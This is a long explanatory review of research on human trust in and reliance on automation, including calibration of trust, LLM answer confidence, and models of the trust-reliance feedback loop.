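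Lee and See also cite evidence closer to automation. In a 2002 brain-imaging study by Rilling and colleagues, people played a repeated game in which they could cooperate or not. The orbital frontal cortex was active after cooperation with either a person or a computer, but part of the striatum was active only with people. People may therefore respond to a cooperative machine in some of the ways they respond to a person. Lee and See also quote an operator who told Zuboff that he used to judge a boiler by its sounds, colours and smells. After computerisation he said, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells". He had also lost information about the boiler, so his unease had an analytic basis too.

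### Mood, liking and errors

Several experiments have directly tested the role of feeling, using a simulation of airport security in which people search X-ray images of luggage for weapons. Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, let 253 undergraduates use an automatic screener if they chose. Trust in the screener and positive feelings towards it both increased its use. Neither the students' confidence in their own ability nor their wish to reduce mental effort had a significant effect.

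Trust and positive feelings also increased how much the students monitored the screener for mistakes. This is surprising, because Muir and Moray's operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it. This may be because the students could monitor the screener only after choosing to use it, so frequent users had more opportunities to monitor it.

In 2011 Stephanie Merritt published an experiment in which participants watched video clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, and then did an X-ray screening task with a fictitious automated aid. She measured their attitudes and reliance at five points. Happiness increased both trust in the aid and liking for it throughout the task. Early on, liking was the only measure that significantly predicted reliance, and trust predicted it later. Participants' beliefs about the aid's accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance at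 any point.

This result is hard to explain with a purely analytic account, although perceived accuracy could still have affected reliance indirectly, through trust. It also complicates Lee and See's view, because if trust is ultimately a feeling, one might expect it to predict reliance at the same times as liking does. The difference in timing suggests that people can like a system before they have enough experience with it for trust to affect their reliance much.

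Other experiments have reproduced only part of Merritt's pattern. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, participants screened X-rays with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and what they believed was another person. Many made little use of either. Among those who relied on advice, people who liked the automation better than the person increased their relative reliance on it during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither liking nor trust predicted which adviser they relied on.

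Shirase's dissertation *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* (2026), which Merritt supervised, studied happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear. The experiment induced some of these emotions, but they had no significant relationship with trust in the screening aid or reliance on it. People's general readiness to trust strongly predicted how much they trusted the aid at first. RealKM's *How trust in autonomous products emerges* quotes researchers who had also expected sad people to be more suspicious and happy people more trusting, but found that it "wasn't even close to that simple".

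However, changing people's mood may be the wrong way to test the affective process in Lee and See's model. That process is a response to the automation itself, such as irritation when it fails, and a sad video has nothing to do with how the aid behaves. These experiments are therefore weak evidence for or against the model.

Schwark and Rice (2016), in *An affect-trust (A-T) model with regards to technological errors*, studied feelings about smoke detector errors. Their two experiments covered false alarms and misses (fires the detector fails to report). They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between a cause and an effect passes through an intermediate variable, and found that feelings accounted for almost all of the link between each type of error and trust. On this evidence, an error reduces trust mainly by making people feel worse about the detector, much as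 Lee and See would predict.

But the statistics alone cannot establish that feeling came first. Someone might decide that a detector is unreliable, trust it less, and only then start to dislike it. Also, if a trust rating partly measures feeling, as Lee and See's account implies, a separate rating of feeling will explain much of it almost automatically. It would help to give everyone a detector with the same track record and vary only how they feel about it, for example by giving some of them a more pleasant alarm.

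### When appearance outruns capability

Restyling a display can change how much people trust a system, even if the system itself stays the same. Many of the studies Lee and See collected on this subject concern websites. In 2001 Fogg and colleagues surveyed more than 1,400 people online and found that a site's credibility depended heavily on its "real world feel", which included quick responses, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. A formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, while an informal one made it seem less so. Kim and Moon found in 1998 that cool colours and a balanced layout could increase trust.

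Some of these cues are reasonable evidence of trustworthiness. A customer can more easily complain to a company with a real address, and quick responses are a small part of good performance. The author's photograph is a clearer case of trust exceeding capability, because it doesn't affect the quality of the research.

Appearance also matters in more dangerous work. Yeh and Wickens (2001) found that more realistic images increased people's trust in an aid that points out possible targets, and their reliance on its cues. Ockerman (1999) found that pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. More urgent warnings increase compliance even when many of them are false.

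Lee and See suggest that concrete examples and vivid images provoke stronger feelings than abstract data. This is plausible, but the pilots might also have judged by category, taking detailed pictures as a sign of carefully prepared advice. As Lee and See report them, these studies measured trust and reliance rather than feeling, so they are better evidence that appearance matters than of why it does.

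Speech can lead people to put a computer in the wrong category. Lee and See warn that if designers make a computer a conversational partner, people may attribute human characteristics to it and form false expectations. They have a similar worry about Miller's 2002 proposal to give computers etiquette, because people may assume that a system with the manners of a competent assistant is also competent. But Gong and colleagues found in 2001 that people trusted a system less when it mixed human and synthetic speech than when it used only synthetic speech. Photographs can also backfire, because some people see them as manipulative.

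The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's prose. People who write clearly and confidently often know their subject, so a reader may put a chatbot's fluent answer in the same category as expert advice. A warm tone may also make the reader like the chatbot. But a language model can write just as fluently and warmly when its answer is wrong.

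## Calibration, resolution and specificity: when trust is appropriate

People may trust a chatbot's answer too much because it is fluent. To tell whether they do, we need to compare their trust with the chatbot's capability. Lee and See compare trust with capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity.

### Trust plotted against capability

Lee and See draw a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Trust is perfectly calibrated on the diagonal line, where it equals capability. Trust above the line is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which may lead to disuse.

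"Distrust" here means that people trust a system less than its capabilities warrant, even if they think well of it. Kraus gives the example of drivers who keep control of a car although the automation would drive more efficiently and safely. People who think badly of a bad system do not distrust it in this sense, because their trust matches its capabilities and is therefore well calibrated.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and it appears on the graph as steepness. It is poor when a large range of capability corresponds to a small range of trust, as when someone trusts a superb system only slightly more than a mediocre one. Anyone whose trust is on the diagonal at every level of capability is well calibrated and must also have good resolution. But good resolution doesn't guarantee good calibration, because a person's trust can rise in step with capability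 and still always be too low by the same amount.

Functional specificity is the degree to which a person's trust reflects the capabilities of separate functions and modes rather than only the system as a whole. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows capability from moment to moment rather than only over the long term, including when the situation changes, such as when a car enters fog. The trust of the Royal Majesty's officers had low temporal specificity because it matched the GPS receiver's long record but not its condition after the antenna cable came loose. How quickly trust adjusts to such a change depends on the feedback between trust and reliance.

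### Three users of one app

Lee and See give no formulas for these ideas, but we can quantify them by treating trust as a person's estimate of the chance that the automation will succeed. This simplifies their definition, since an estimate is a belief and they regard trust as an attitude.

Suppose a nature app identifies birds, plants and insects from photographs, and people use these three functions equally often. For each function, let c be the chance that the app is right and t the user's estimate of that chance. The calibration error is t − c, which is positive for overtrust and negative for distrust. Resolution is the slope of t on c, or how many points t rises, on average, for each point that c rises. A slope of 1 is ideal. Functional specificity is whether t differs between functions, and temporal specificity is whether t changes when c changes.

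| | Birds | Plants | Insects | Average | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App's true success rate | 95% | 80% | 50% | 75% | |
| User A's estimate | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| User B's estimate | 85% | 70% | 40% | 65% | 1 |
| User C's estimate | 80% | 75% | 70% | 75% | 0.21 |

A doesn't distinguish between the functions. C does, so her trust has some functional specificity, but her estimates rise only about a fifth as fast as the app's success rate. B underestimates every function by 10 points but has perfect resolution. A survey that asked only about the app as a whole would probably find that A and C had exactly the right amount of trust and that B had too little.

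To see how these errors affect the results, suppose each user relies on a function if its estimated accuracy is higher than the user's own accuracy, and otherwise identifies the photograph unaided. The next table shows how often each user gets the right answer.

| User's own accuracy | User A | User B | User C | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| 60% | 75.0% | 78.3% | 75.0% | 78.3% |

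User A relies on the app for everything in both cases. When the users' own accuracy is 72%, B relies on it only for birds. He identifies plants himself because he thinks the app gets 70% of them right, when it actually gets 80%. C relies on the app for birds and plants and identifies insects herself. That is the best possible policy, even though her estimates of the app's accuracy for birds and insects are further from the truth than B's.

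If B and C are each right 60% of the time without the app, B makes the best choice for every function, but C does not. C now relies on the app for insects, because she estimates its accuracy at 70%, and gets only half of them right. Her estimates have not changed, but her estimate for insects is now above her own accuracy, while the app's actual accuracy is below it.

An error in trust, however large, therefore matters only if the user's own accuracy lies between the app's estimated and true accuracy. The error then lowers the user's accuracy by the difference between his own accuracy and the app's. If B identified 72% of birds correctly himself and thought the app managed only 73%, he would still correctly rely on it for birds.

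Calibration still matters because designers rarely know how accurate each user is. If a user's own accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, the average loss on a function, in percentage points, is the square of the calibration error divided by 200. Across the three functions, A loses 1.75 points on average, C about 1.1 and B only 0.5. So if a designer knows nothing about the users, B's steady underestimates do the least harm, and the most harmful errors are large ones about single functions, which an average can hide.

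The example also assumes that people know their own accuracy. Suppose C is right 60% of the time but thinks she is right 72% of the time. She will identify insects herself and achieve 78.3%, the best possible result, because her overconfidence cancels out her overtrust. An experimenter who only watched what she did would wrongly conclude that she had judged the app correctly.

We should therefore not expect calibration to predict performance closely. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) studied an aid whose reliability changed in steps between 80% and 95%. They found that calibration was only weakly related to how well people did the task or detected the aid's failures. One possible reason is that the aid was better than most participants even at 80%, so moderate errors in trust would seldom have changed whether they should rely on it.

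### Whether distrust spreads

Lee and See's main evidence for functional specificity comes from the simulated pasteurisation plant. In Lee and Moray's experiments, one of the plant's three controllers sometimes failed while the other two worked perfectly. Operators lost trust only in the faulty controller. Distrust also stayed within one component in Muir and Moray's study.

Later experiments with other tasks mostly found that loss of trust in one aid did spread to others. Around 2010, Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* compared component-specific trust, in which people judge each aid separately, with system-wide trust, in which they treat a group of aids as a unit. Thirty-six participants monitored two gauges, each with its own automated aid, while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. According to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust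 Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016), aids in this research were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and an unreliable aid reduced people's trust in a reliable one.

With only two gauges, one bad aid is half of the system, so doubting the whole system might be reasonable. Rice and Geels therefore used four gauges, and Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight, only one of which had an unreliable aid. Distrust still spread, and in the experiment with eight gauges, false alarms had a stronger effect than missed faults.

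When one aid fails, people usually lose the most trust in that aid and a smaller amount in the others. This spread is hard to prevent, as *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) shows in its review of earlier attempts. One team gave participants feedback on the performance of every component, and another made four drones differ in colour, wing shape and size. In both cases, the unreliable component still lowered trust in the reliable ones.

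Rice and colleagues also looked for the effect outside the laboratory. They asked 94 people in the United States to imagine a flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake and that the pilot had blamed the automation. All the participants then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat video monitor. In a second study, 120 people imagined a rental car, in some cases with a faulty low-fuel light. Rice and colleagues report that trust fell in the other devices as well as the one that failed. However, their main statistical tests combine all five devices, so the results could have been significant even if people had lost trust only in the faulty one.

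How negatively people said they felt when automation fails predicted how much trust they lost in the working devices, accounting for 21% of the variation in the flight study and 18% in the car study. None of the other personal characteristics measured, about a dozen in all, including age, education and experience with automation, predicted this loss. The result fits Lee and See's view that feeling plays a large part in trust, although people who say they react badly to failures might be expected to give lower ratings afterwards.

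It is sometimes reasonable for distrust of one function to spread to others. Oxygen masks that drop for no reason may indicate poor maintenance, and the same mechanics probably look after the landing gear. High functional specificity is appropriate only if the functions fail independently. The experimenters knew that their gauges failed independently, but participants had to work that out from a short session. When aids are independent, spreading distrust can hurt performance, as in a simulated flight task by Bean, Rice and Keller, where people who treated the aids as a unit did worse with all of them.

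Lopez and colleagues suggest two reasons why the pasteurisation studies had a different result. The operators in those studies took part over several days, whereas most participants in the later experiments had less than an hour. The later experiments also often added time pressure or a second task, which leaves people less able to choose when to rely on each aid. The two explanations are hard to separate because the studies that found component-specific trust differed from the others in several ways.

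Lopez and colleagues tried to encourage component-specific trust by giving components different voices. Eighty-two students used a simulated smart home to adjust the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half of them had one assistant for all four rooms, while the others had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. All the controls worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living room control worked only 60% of the time, while the other three still worked perfectly. Students rated their trust in each room's control from 0 to 100.

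| Average trust | All rooms reliable | Living room unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| One voice: living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice: other rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices: living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices: other rooms | 45 | 42 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room. With one voice, trust in the other rooms changed too, which Lopez and colleagues take as a sign of system-wide trust. But trust in those rooms rose, whereas in the earlier experiments it had fallen. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the students with one voice may instead have been calibrating their trust. Those students' trust in the reliable rooms and the unreliable one ended up differing by about 44 points, compared with about 18 points for the students with four voices. By Lee and See's standards, the students with one voice arguably distinguished better between good and bad controls. The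 number of voices had no significant effect on how often students used the automation.

There is less evidence on temporal specificity, but the studies Lee and See cite suggest that people can learn when to trust a system. Masalonis found in 2000 that training helped air traffic controllers trust decision aids more appropriately when the aids' reliability depended on the situation. In another study from that year, pilots who knew that a display predicting aircraft movements was imperfect divided their attention better between its predictions and the raw data.

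### Confidence in a language model's answers

Users of the nature app had three success rates to learn. With a language model, the chance of a correct answer can change with every question, so users need to judge each answer separately.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. They showed 301 participants questions with a language model's answers, usually with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some were multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, and others were trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. The researchers compared participants' estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs and did not show to participants.

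They measured calibration by sorting the estimates into bands, such as 70% to 80%, and comparing the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right. People were much less well calibrated than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

They also measured discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, using a statistic called AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

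| Model | AUC of the model's own confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

These measures differ slightly from Lee and See's concepts. User A, who thinks the nature app is right 75% of the time for everything, would be perfectly calibrated by this method, because the app gets 75% of those photographs right, but his AUC would be 0.5. B and C would both have an AUC of 0.77, despite their different slopes, because they rank the functions in the same order and AUC depends only on that order. Someone who knew the three success rates exactly would score no higher, since nobody can tell from the rates alone which bird the app will get wrong.

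The calibration gap probably depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to better answers would expect too much. The choice of questions is less likely to explain why people had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second set of experiments, longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were appropriately less confident when the phrase expressed more uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues therefore simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only people's estimates from cases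 where the two matched. This narrowed both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap.

Yet people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. The nature app example suggests why. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and earlier research had found that people without expertise got about 35% of such questions right. A person who would do worse alone should accept the model's answer even if it has a 45% chance of being right. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. They had learned which answers to doubt, but when they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

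Better communication also cannot give people more information than the model has about its own errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models' confidence scores typically have an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. It simulates a model with an AUC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to discard 52% of its correct ones.

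### Ratings and success rates have no common scale

Steyvers and colleagues could measure calibration because they asked for probabilities, which they could compare directly with success rates. Most studies of trust use ratings, and a rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. Without a common scale, researchers can't draw the diagonal line on Lee and See's graph or tell overtrust from distrust.

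Students in the smart home experiment rated their trust at about 46 out of 100 when every control worked perfectly. If they were estimating the system's reliability as a percentage, they severely distrusted it. But they might have meant that they were keeping an open mind after 12 trials, or that they hardly needed help to move a slider. The fall in trust after the living room control failed is meaningful because the same people gave both ratings on the same scale. So ratings can show whether trust changes in the right direction, but usually not whether it is at the right level.

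In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to make scores from a nine-item questionnaire easier to interpret. The questionnaire measures a person's readiness to trust a technology. They gave it to 711 people who had watched a video about facial recognition for policing, and to 227 who had watched one about biometric payments. Participants also chose a description of their trust, from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it", which the researchers used to divide the scores into ranges. They treat moderate to high trust as desirable, very low trust as undertrust and complete trust as possible overtrust.

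The ranges help researchers describe a score in words, but they can't establish calibration, because Beltrão and colleagues did not measure how well either technology worked. If a facial recognition system often identifies the wrong person, someone who mostly distrusts it has judged it correctly. Beltrão and colleagues accept that scores depend on context and are hard to compare between studies.

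Another approach is to measure people's behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. They reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour and found that researchers had not agreed on how to define or measure it. Under a common definition, people rely appropriately if they accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

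This avoids the problem of scales, but it means judging people by the outcome of each case rather than by what they could have known. Someone who always accepts the nature app's bird identifications will be wrong 5% of the time, and each of those cases counts as over-reliance. Yet accepting them all is the best policy for anyone who is less than 95% accurate and can't tell which ones are wrong. Lee and See's standard is fairer to that user because it compares her trust with the app's capability, rather than with whether the app was right about a particular photograph.

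Behaviour also depends on more than trust, as user C's overconfidence showed. A thorough study would therefore measure trust, reliance and capability separately but in comparable units. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose doing this with ratio scales, which have a true zero, in a game people play with a robot. Asking people for probabilities is simpler but may miss how they feel.

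### When people and AI share the same evidence

Even with a perfect measure, matching trust to capability might not lead to the best decisions. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examine this possibility in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, using a mathematical model of a worker choosing between two answers. She has her own evidence and sees an AI's assessment, which is based partly on evidence she already has. For example, she and the AI may both be relying on the same textbook. If she treats the AI's assessment as independent, she counts the shared evidence twice. This mistake is called correlation neglect.

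In the model, a worker who completely neglects the overlap adds her own evidence to the AI's evidence multiplied by a weight, β. Kong and colleagues call this weight trust. At β = 1 she gives the AI's evidence full weight, and below 1 she undertrusts it. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that she already has, and k the AI's capability divided by hers, where capability means how informative the evidence is. It follows from their equations that the most accurate weight for this worker is

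β = (1 − λ) / (1 − kλ)

The best β is the ratio of the weights that an ideal reasoner would give to the AI's evidence and to the worker's. If the AI is less capable than the worker, the best β is below 1, so undertrust partly or wholly makes up for her double-counting. If they are equally capable, she should give the AI's evidence full weight, and if the AI is more capable, she should give it more than full weight.

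Suppose a worker is right 76.0% of the time alone. The AI's evidence is half as informative as hers, so the AI alone is right 69.1% of the time, and she already has 90% of its evidence. If she gives the AI full weight, her accuracy falls to 75.3%. The best weight is about 0.18, which raises her accuracy to 76.1%. Undertrust therefore helps in this case, but her accuracy varies by less than one percentage point.

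Kong and colleagues then applied the model to data from the ChatBench experiment. Their sample contained 2,199 answers from 315 workers to multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

The workers gave the AI's evidence only about 0.285 of the weight an ideal reasoner would have given it. This undertrust protected them from little, because they and the AI shared little evidence that could be double-counted. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data were inconsistent with workers ignoring it completely. Both AIs were also more accurate than the workers alone. Workers using GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o by itself. A simulated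 rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and GPT-4o's record on the question, was right 87.7% of the time.

The same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers with Llama. The rule used only the worker's confidence and Llama's record, whereas the workers could also read Llama's response and judge its reasoning. A person who can spot a bad argument may therefore do better than someone with perfectly calibrated trust in the model's average performance.

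The theoretical objection is sound, but it applies mainly to an AI that is weaker than its user and repeats what the user already knows. It also only partly contradicts Lee and See. In Kong and colleagues' model, the worker knows exactly how capable the AI is, and β describes how heavily she uses its evidence. In Lee and See's terms, β is closer to reliance than to trust. A doctor may correctly believe that a colleague is an excellent diagnostician and still give the colleague's opinion little extra weight, because both have read the same scan.

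## The loop between trust and reliance

People learn much of what they know about a machine by using it, and whether they use it depends partly on how much they already trust it. Lee and See therefore describe trust and reliance as a closed loop.

The driver with adaptive cruise control in the earlier example notices the car braking late behind a motorcycle and comes to believe that it detects motorcycles badly. Her trust falls, so on a road full of motorcycles she intends to do the braking herself, and she switches the system off. From then on she observes her own braking instead of the car's, so she gets no new evidence that could change her belief.

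Other things influence each link in the loop:

| Link | What else enters |
|---|---|
| From information to belief | Reputation, gossip, the look of the interface |
| From belief to trust | Readiness to trust, culture, organisational structure |
| From trust to intention | Workload, effort of engaging the automation, perceived risk, self-confidence, a wish to explore |
| From intention to reliance | Lack of time, mistakes in setting up the automation |
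| From reliance to what the automation does | Weather, poor maintenance and anything else that changes its capability |

Self-confidence is the best studied of these. Operators of the simulated pasteurisation plant tended to choose manual control when they trusted themselves more than the controller. In 1997 Kantowitz and colleagues found that a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew well, where they were confident of finding their own way. If people compare their trust in automation with their confidence in themselves, low trust alone does not determine whether they rely on it. In another study, drivers who trusted neither the automated hazard signs nor themselves had a higher workload.

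### Lee and Moray's equations

In 1992 Lee and Moray put part of this loop into numbers. Operators of the plant had rated their trust after each of 60 trials, spread over three days. Ordinary regression could predict trust from the plant's performance and faults on the same trial, but it ignored everything that had happened before. Lee and Moray therefore fitted a time-series model, which also uses earlier values. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give its general form, and with Lee and Moray's coefficients it is

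T(t) = 0.570 T(t − 1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t − 1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t − 1) + noise

T(t) is trust on trial t, on a scale from 1 to 10. P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the fault, meaning how far a control departed from the operator's setting. Lee and Moray coded average departures of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The first term carries over 57% of the previous trial's trust, which gives trust its inertia. The terms for the previous trial's performance and fault cancel some of what carries over, so a change in performance or fault has most of its effect on trust immediately. Adding terms from two trials back did not improve the equation's fit.

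The equation predicts quite different results for a fault that lasts one trial and one that stays. For the largest fault, and leaving aside any lost production, it gives these changes in trust:

| Trial | Fault on trial 1 only | Fault on every trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.96 | −2.96 |
| 2 | −0.50 | −3.46 |
| 3 | −0.29 | −3.75 |
| 4 | −0.16 | −3.91 |
| Eventually | 0 | −4.13 |

In the equation, trust regains most of its loss one trial after a brief fault, and under a lasting fault it keeps sinking towards a floor. According to Lee and See, real operators' trust under a lasting fault declines only until they understand the fault and learn to work around it, which the equation cannot reproduce. Other studies they cite found that a small fault with unpredictable results could damage trust more than a large constant one, but F measures only the fault's size. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues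 add that the equation does not explain why trust should be a weighted sum of these quantities, and that it is hard to apply outside the experiment it came from.

The best-known result attached to this work is that a model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in operators' reliance. According to the abstract of Lee's thesis, the model predicted the use of the plant's three automatic controllers from trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, explain that it also included the operator's previous use of the controller. Lee and See give the range as 60% to 86% and wrongly imply that it came from the equation for trust.

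These extra terms make the high figure weaker evidence about trust. An operator who leaves a controller on for most of the session is easy to predict from the previous trial, and a bias term can account for a steady preference for manual control. In his next experiment, however, Lee found that the biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, and that the model also described their choices under different faults.

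### How distrust can outlast a repair

In Lee and Moray's experiment, trust did not fully recover after a fault was gone and performance had recovered, although their equation implies that it should. Lee and See suggest that the operators could not see the improvement, because an automatic pump controller's performance is visible only while it is controlling the pump. People can observe the performance of automation that provides information even when they don't rely on it. For example, someone who ignores a device that marks possible targets on a screen can still see whether its marks are right.

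The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that each time a user sees the automation operate, her trust moves 30% of the way toward the automation's capability. Trust and capability both start at 0.9. A fault then cuts capability to 0.5, and over three trials her trust falls to 0.78, 0.70 and 0.64. She knows that she succeeds 65% of the time by hand, so she switches to manual control when her trust drops below 0.65.

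She is right to switch, and would have done better to switch sooner. But suppose engineers repair the automation after the third trial, restoring its capability to 0.9. She is no longer watching it, so her trust stays at 0.64. On every later trial she has a 65% chance of success instead of the 90% she would have with the automation.

A second user has seen the same three trials but succeeds only 60% of the time by hand. His trust of 0.64 is still high enough for him to use the automation on the fourth trial, when it has been repaired, and his trust climbs to 0.72, 0.77 and 0.81. He ends up with better results than the first user because his slightly lower manual skill keeps him using the automation.

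One more try would have brought the first user back, since her trust would also have risen to 0.72. If the automation had not been repaired, her chance of success would have fallen from 65% to 50% for that one trial. This is why the model should include exploratory behaviour, in which people knowingly accept worse results to learn how the automation behaves.

Lee and See expected this loop to turn small differences in initial trust into opposite habits. They cite a 1998 study by Fox and Boehm-Davis in which people trusted and relied on automation less if it had started out unreliable, even after it improved. That fits the loop, but people would show the same pattern if they averaged everything they had seen. Renata and Lee have since simulated trust within teams to examine whether members on long missions come to agree about automation or drift towards different endpoints after small disturbances.

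Gao and Lee turned the whole loop into a computational model. Its rule for trust is

T(n) = (1 − s) T(n − 1) + s B(n) + noise

where B is what the operator believes the automation can do and s is the share of the gap that trust closes at each step. With s at 0.3, no noise and an accurate belief, this is the rule in the illustration. Gao and Lee set s at 0.5 and used the same rule for self-confidence. Their simulated operators switch to manual control when self-confidence exceeds trust by 0.27, and return only when trust exceeds self-confidence by the same amount. The double threshold reflects the fact that real operators seldom changed mode within a trial, and it makes distrust last longer. When the automation is out of sight, belief is not frozen as in the illustration but drifts slowly back to where it began.

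In one simulation, Gao and Lee compared automation that operators could always observe with automation that they could observe only while using it. Reliance was the same in both cases until the automation was repaired. After that, operators who could not observe the automation during manual control were more likely to stay in manual control. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why people promptly returned to repaired automation in some earlier experiments but not in others.

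Gao and Lee tested their model against an experiment by See in which 24 people ran a pasteurisation plant, some with sounds that tracked its state and others with meaningless noise. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how operators divided their time between automatic and manual control, but Gao and Lee had chosen some of its settings to fit the same data. Every trial also began in automatic mode, so operators always had a chance to see how the automation performed. The experiment therefore could not show whether distrust persists when operators cannot see the automation working.

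The experiment also hinted that the same loop can affect operators' confidence in their own manual control, which they could judge only by using it. In one condition, faults first disrupted manual control and later the automation. Operators' self-confidence recovered only slightly when the manual faults ended, but rose much more when the automation began to fail and they took over by hand. The loop would produce this pattern, though the averages come from only six people.

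The loop can also sustain too much trust. People monitor trusted automation less, so they may miss its occasional faults and go on trusting it. In a 1996 flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, ten minutes of manual control over a monitoring task substantially improved people's detection of later automation failures. Distrust makes people monitor automation more. Lee's operators looked more often at the controllers they did not trust, which gave them more chances to notice an improvement. Operators stop getting this information only when they switch the controller off.

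### Whether errors change behaviour through trust

In Lee and See's loop, an automation error changes what people do at least partly by changing their trust. Researchers can test this in experiments with alarms by comparing how people respond to false alarms and to misses.

Compliance means acting when a warning system gives a signal, as when a hotel's night porter climbs the stairs because the smoke detector has gone off. Reliance means not acting while the system is silent, as when he stays at his desk. Joachim Meyer drew attention to this distinction in 2001. A porter who has had many false alarms might ignore the next one but still take silence as proof that nothing is burning. If the detector has missed fires, he might run upstairs at every alarm and also patrol the corridors between alarms. Some researchers concluded that there must be two kinds of trust, one in signals and the other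 in silence.

For his 2013 thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, Eric Chancey had 44 people do a flight task while a signalling system warned them of problems. The system was right 90% or 60% of the time, and its errors were mostly false alarms for some people and mostly misses for others. Trust partly explained the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system. It did not explain the effect of reliability on how quickly they reacted, or any effect of the type of error. Chancey advised caution about treating trust as the main link between a system's characteristics and people's responses.

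He and his colleagues then ran a larger experiment, for which they adapted the Chancey scale. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley (2016) report that 88 people did similar tasks, again with reliability of 90% or 60%, half in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group. False alarms reduced compliance but not reliance, and misses reduced reliance but not compliance. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance. For misses and reliance, a Bayesian analysis favoured the conclusion that trust did not mediate the effect, which is stronger evidence against mediation than a failure to detect it.

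Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), explains the difference by arguing that trust can affect behaviour only if people face an obvious choice about whether to depend on the system and recognise a risk in not doing so. The porter has to choose how to respond to an alarm, but silence doesn't force a choice on him, so he may patrol more after a missed fire out of habit, without asking himself how far he trusts the detector.

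This is plausible, but the questionnaire may also have contributed, because respondents rated the system as a whole. Someone who believes every alarm but distrusts the system when it is silent has to combine both opinions in one rating, which may not reflect the distrust that leads him to go out on patrol.

For the separate bases of trust, false alarms affected compliance through purpose and reliance through process, but only in the high-risk group. False alarms had no overall effect on reliance, which is possible if another effect offsets the indirect one. Each combination of risk and error type had only about 22 people, so the findings for each basis need to be replicated. The dissertation also traced a sequence in which false alarms first changed ratings of performance, which then affected the other ratings. This is consistent with Lee and See's idea that people infer one basis from another.

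If trust is only one influence on behaviour, trust ratings should predict behaviour imperfectly. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance generally correlate positively, but that the strength of the correlation varies widely. They cite evidence that the correlation is stronger when combat automation is more complex and the situation is more novel, the conditions in which Lee and See expected trust to matter most.

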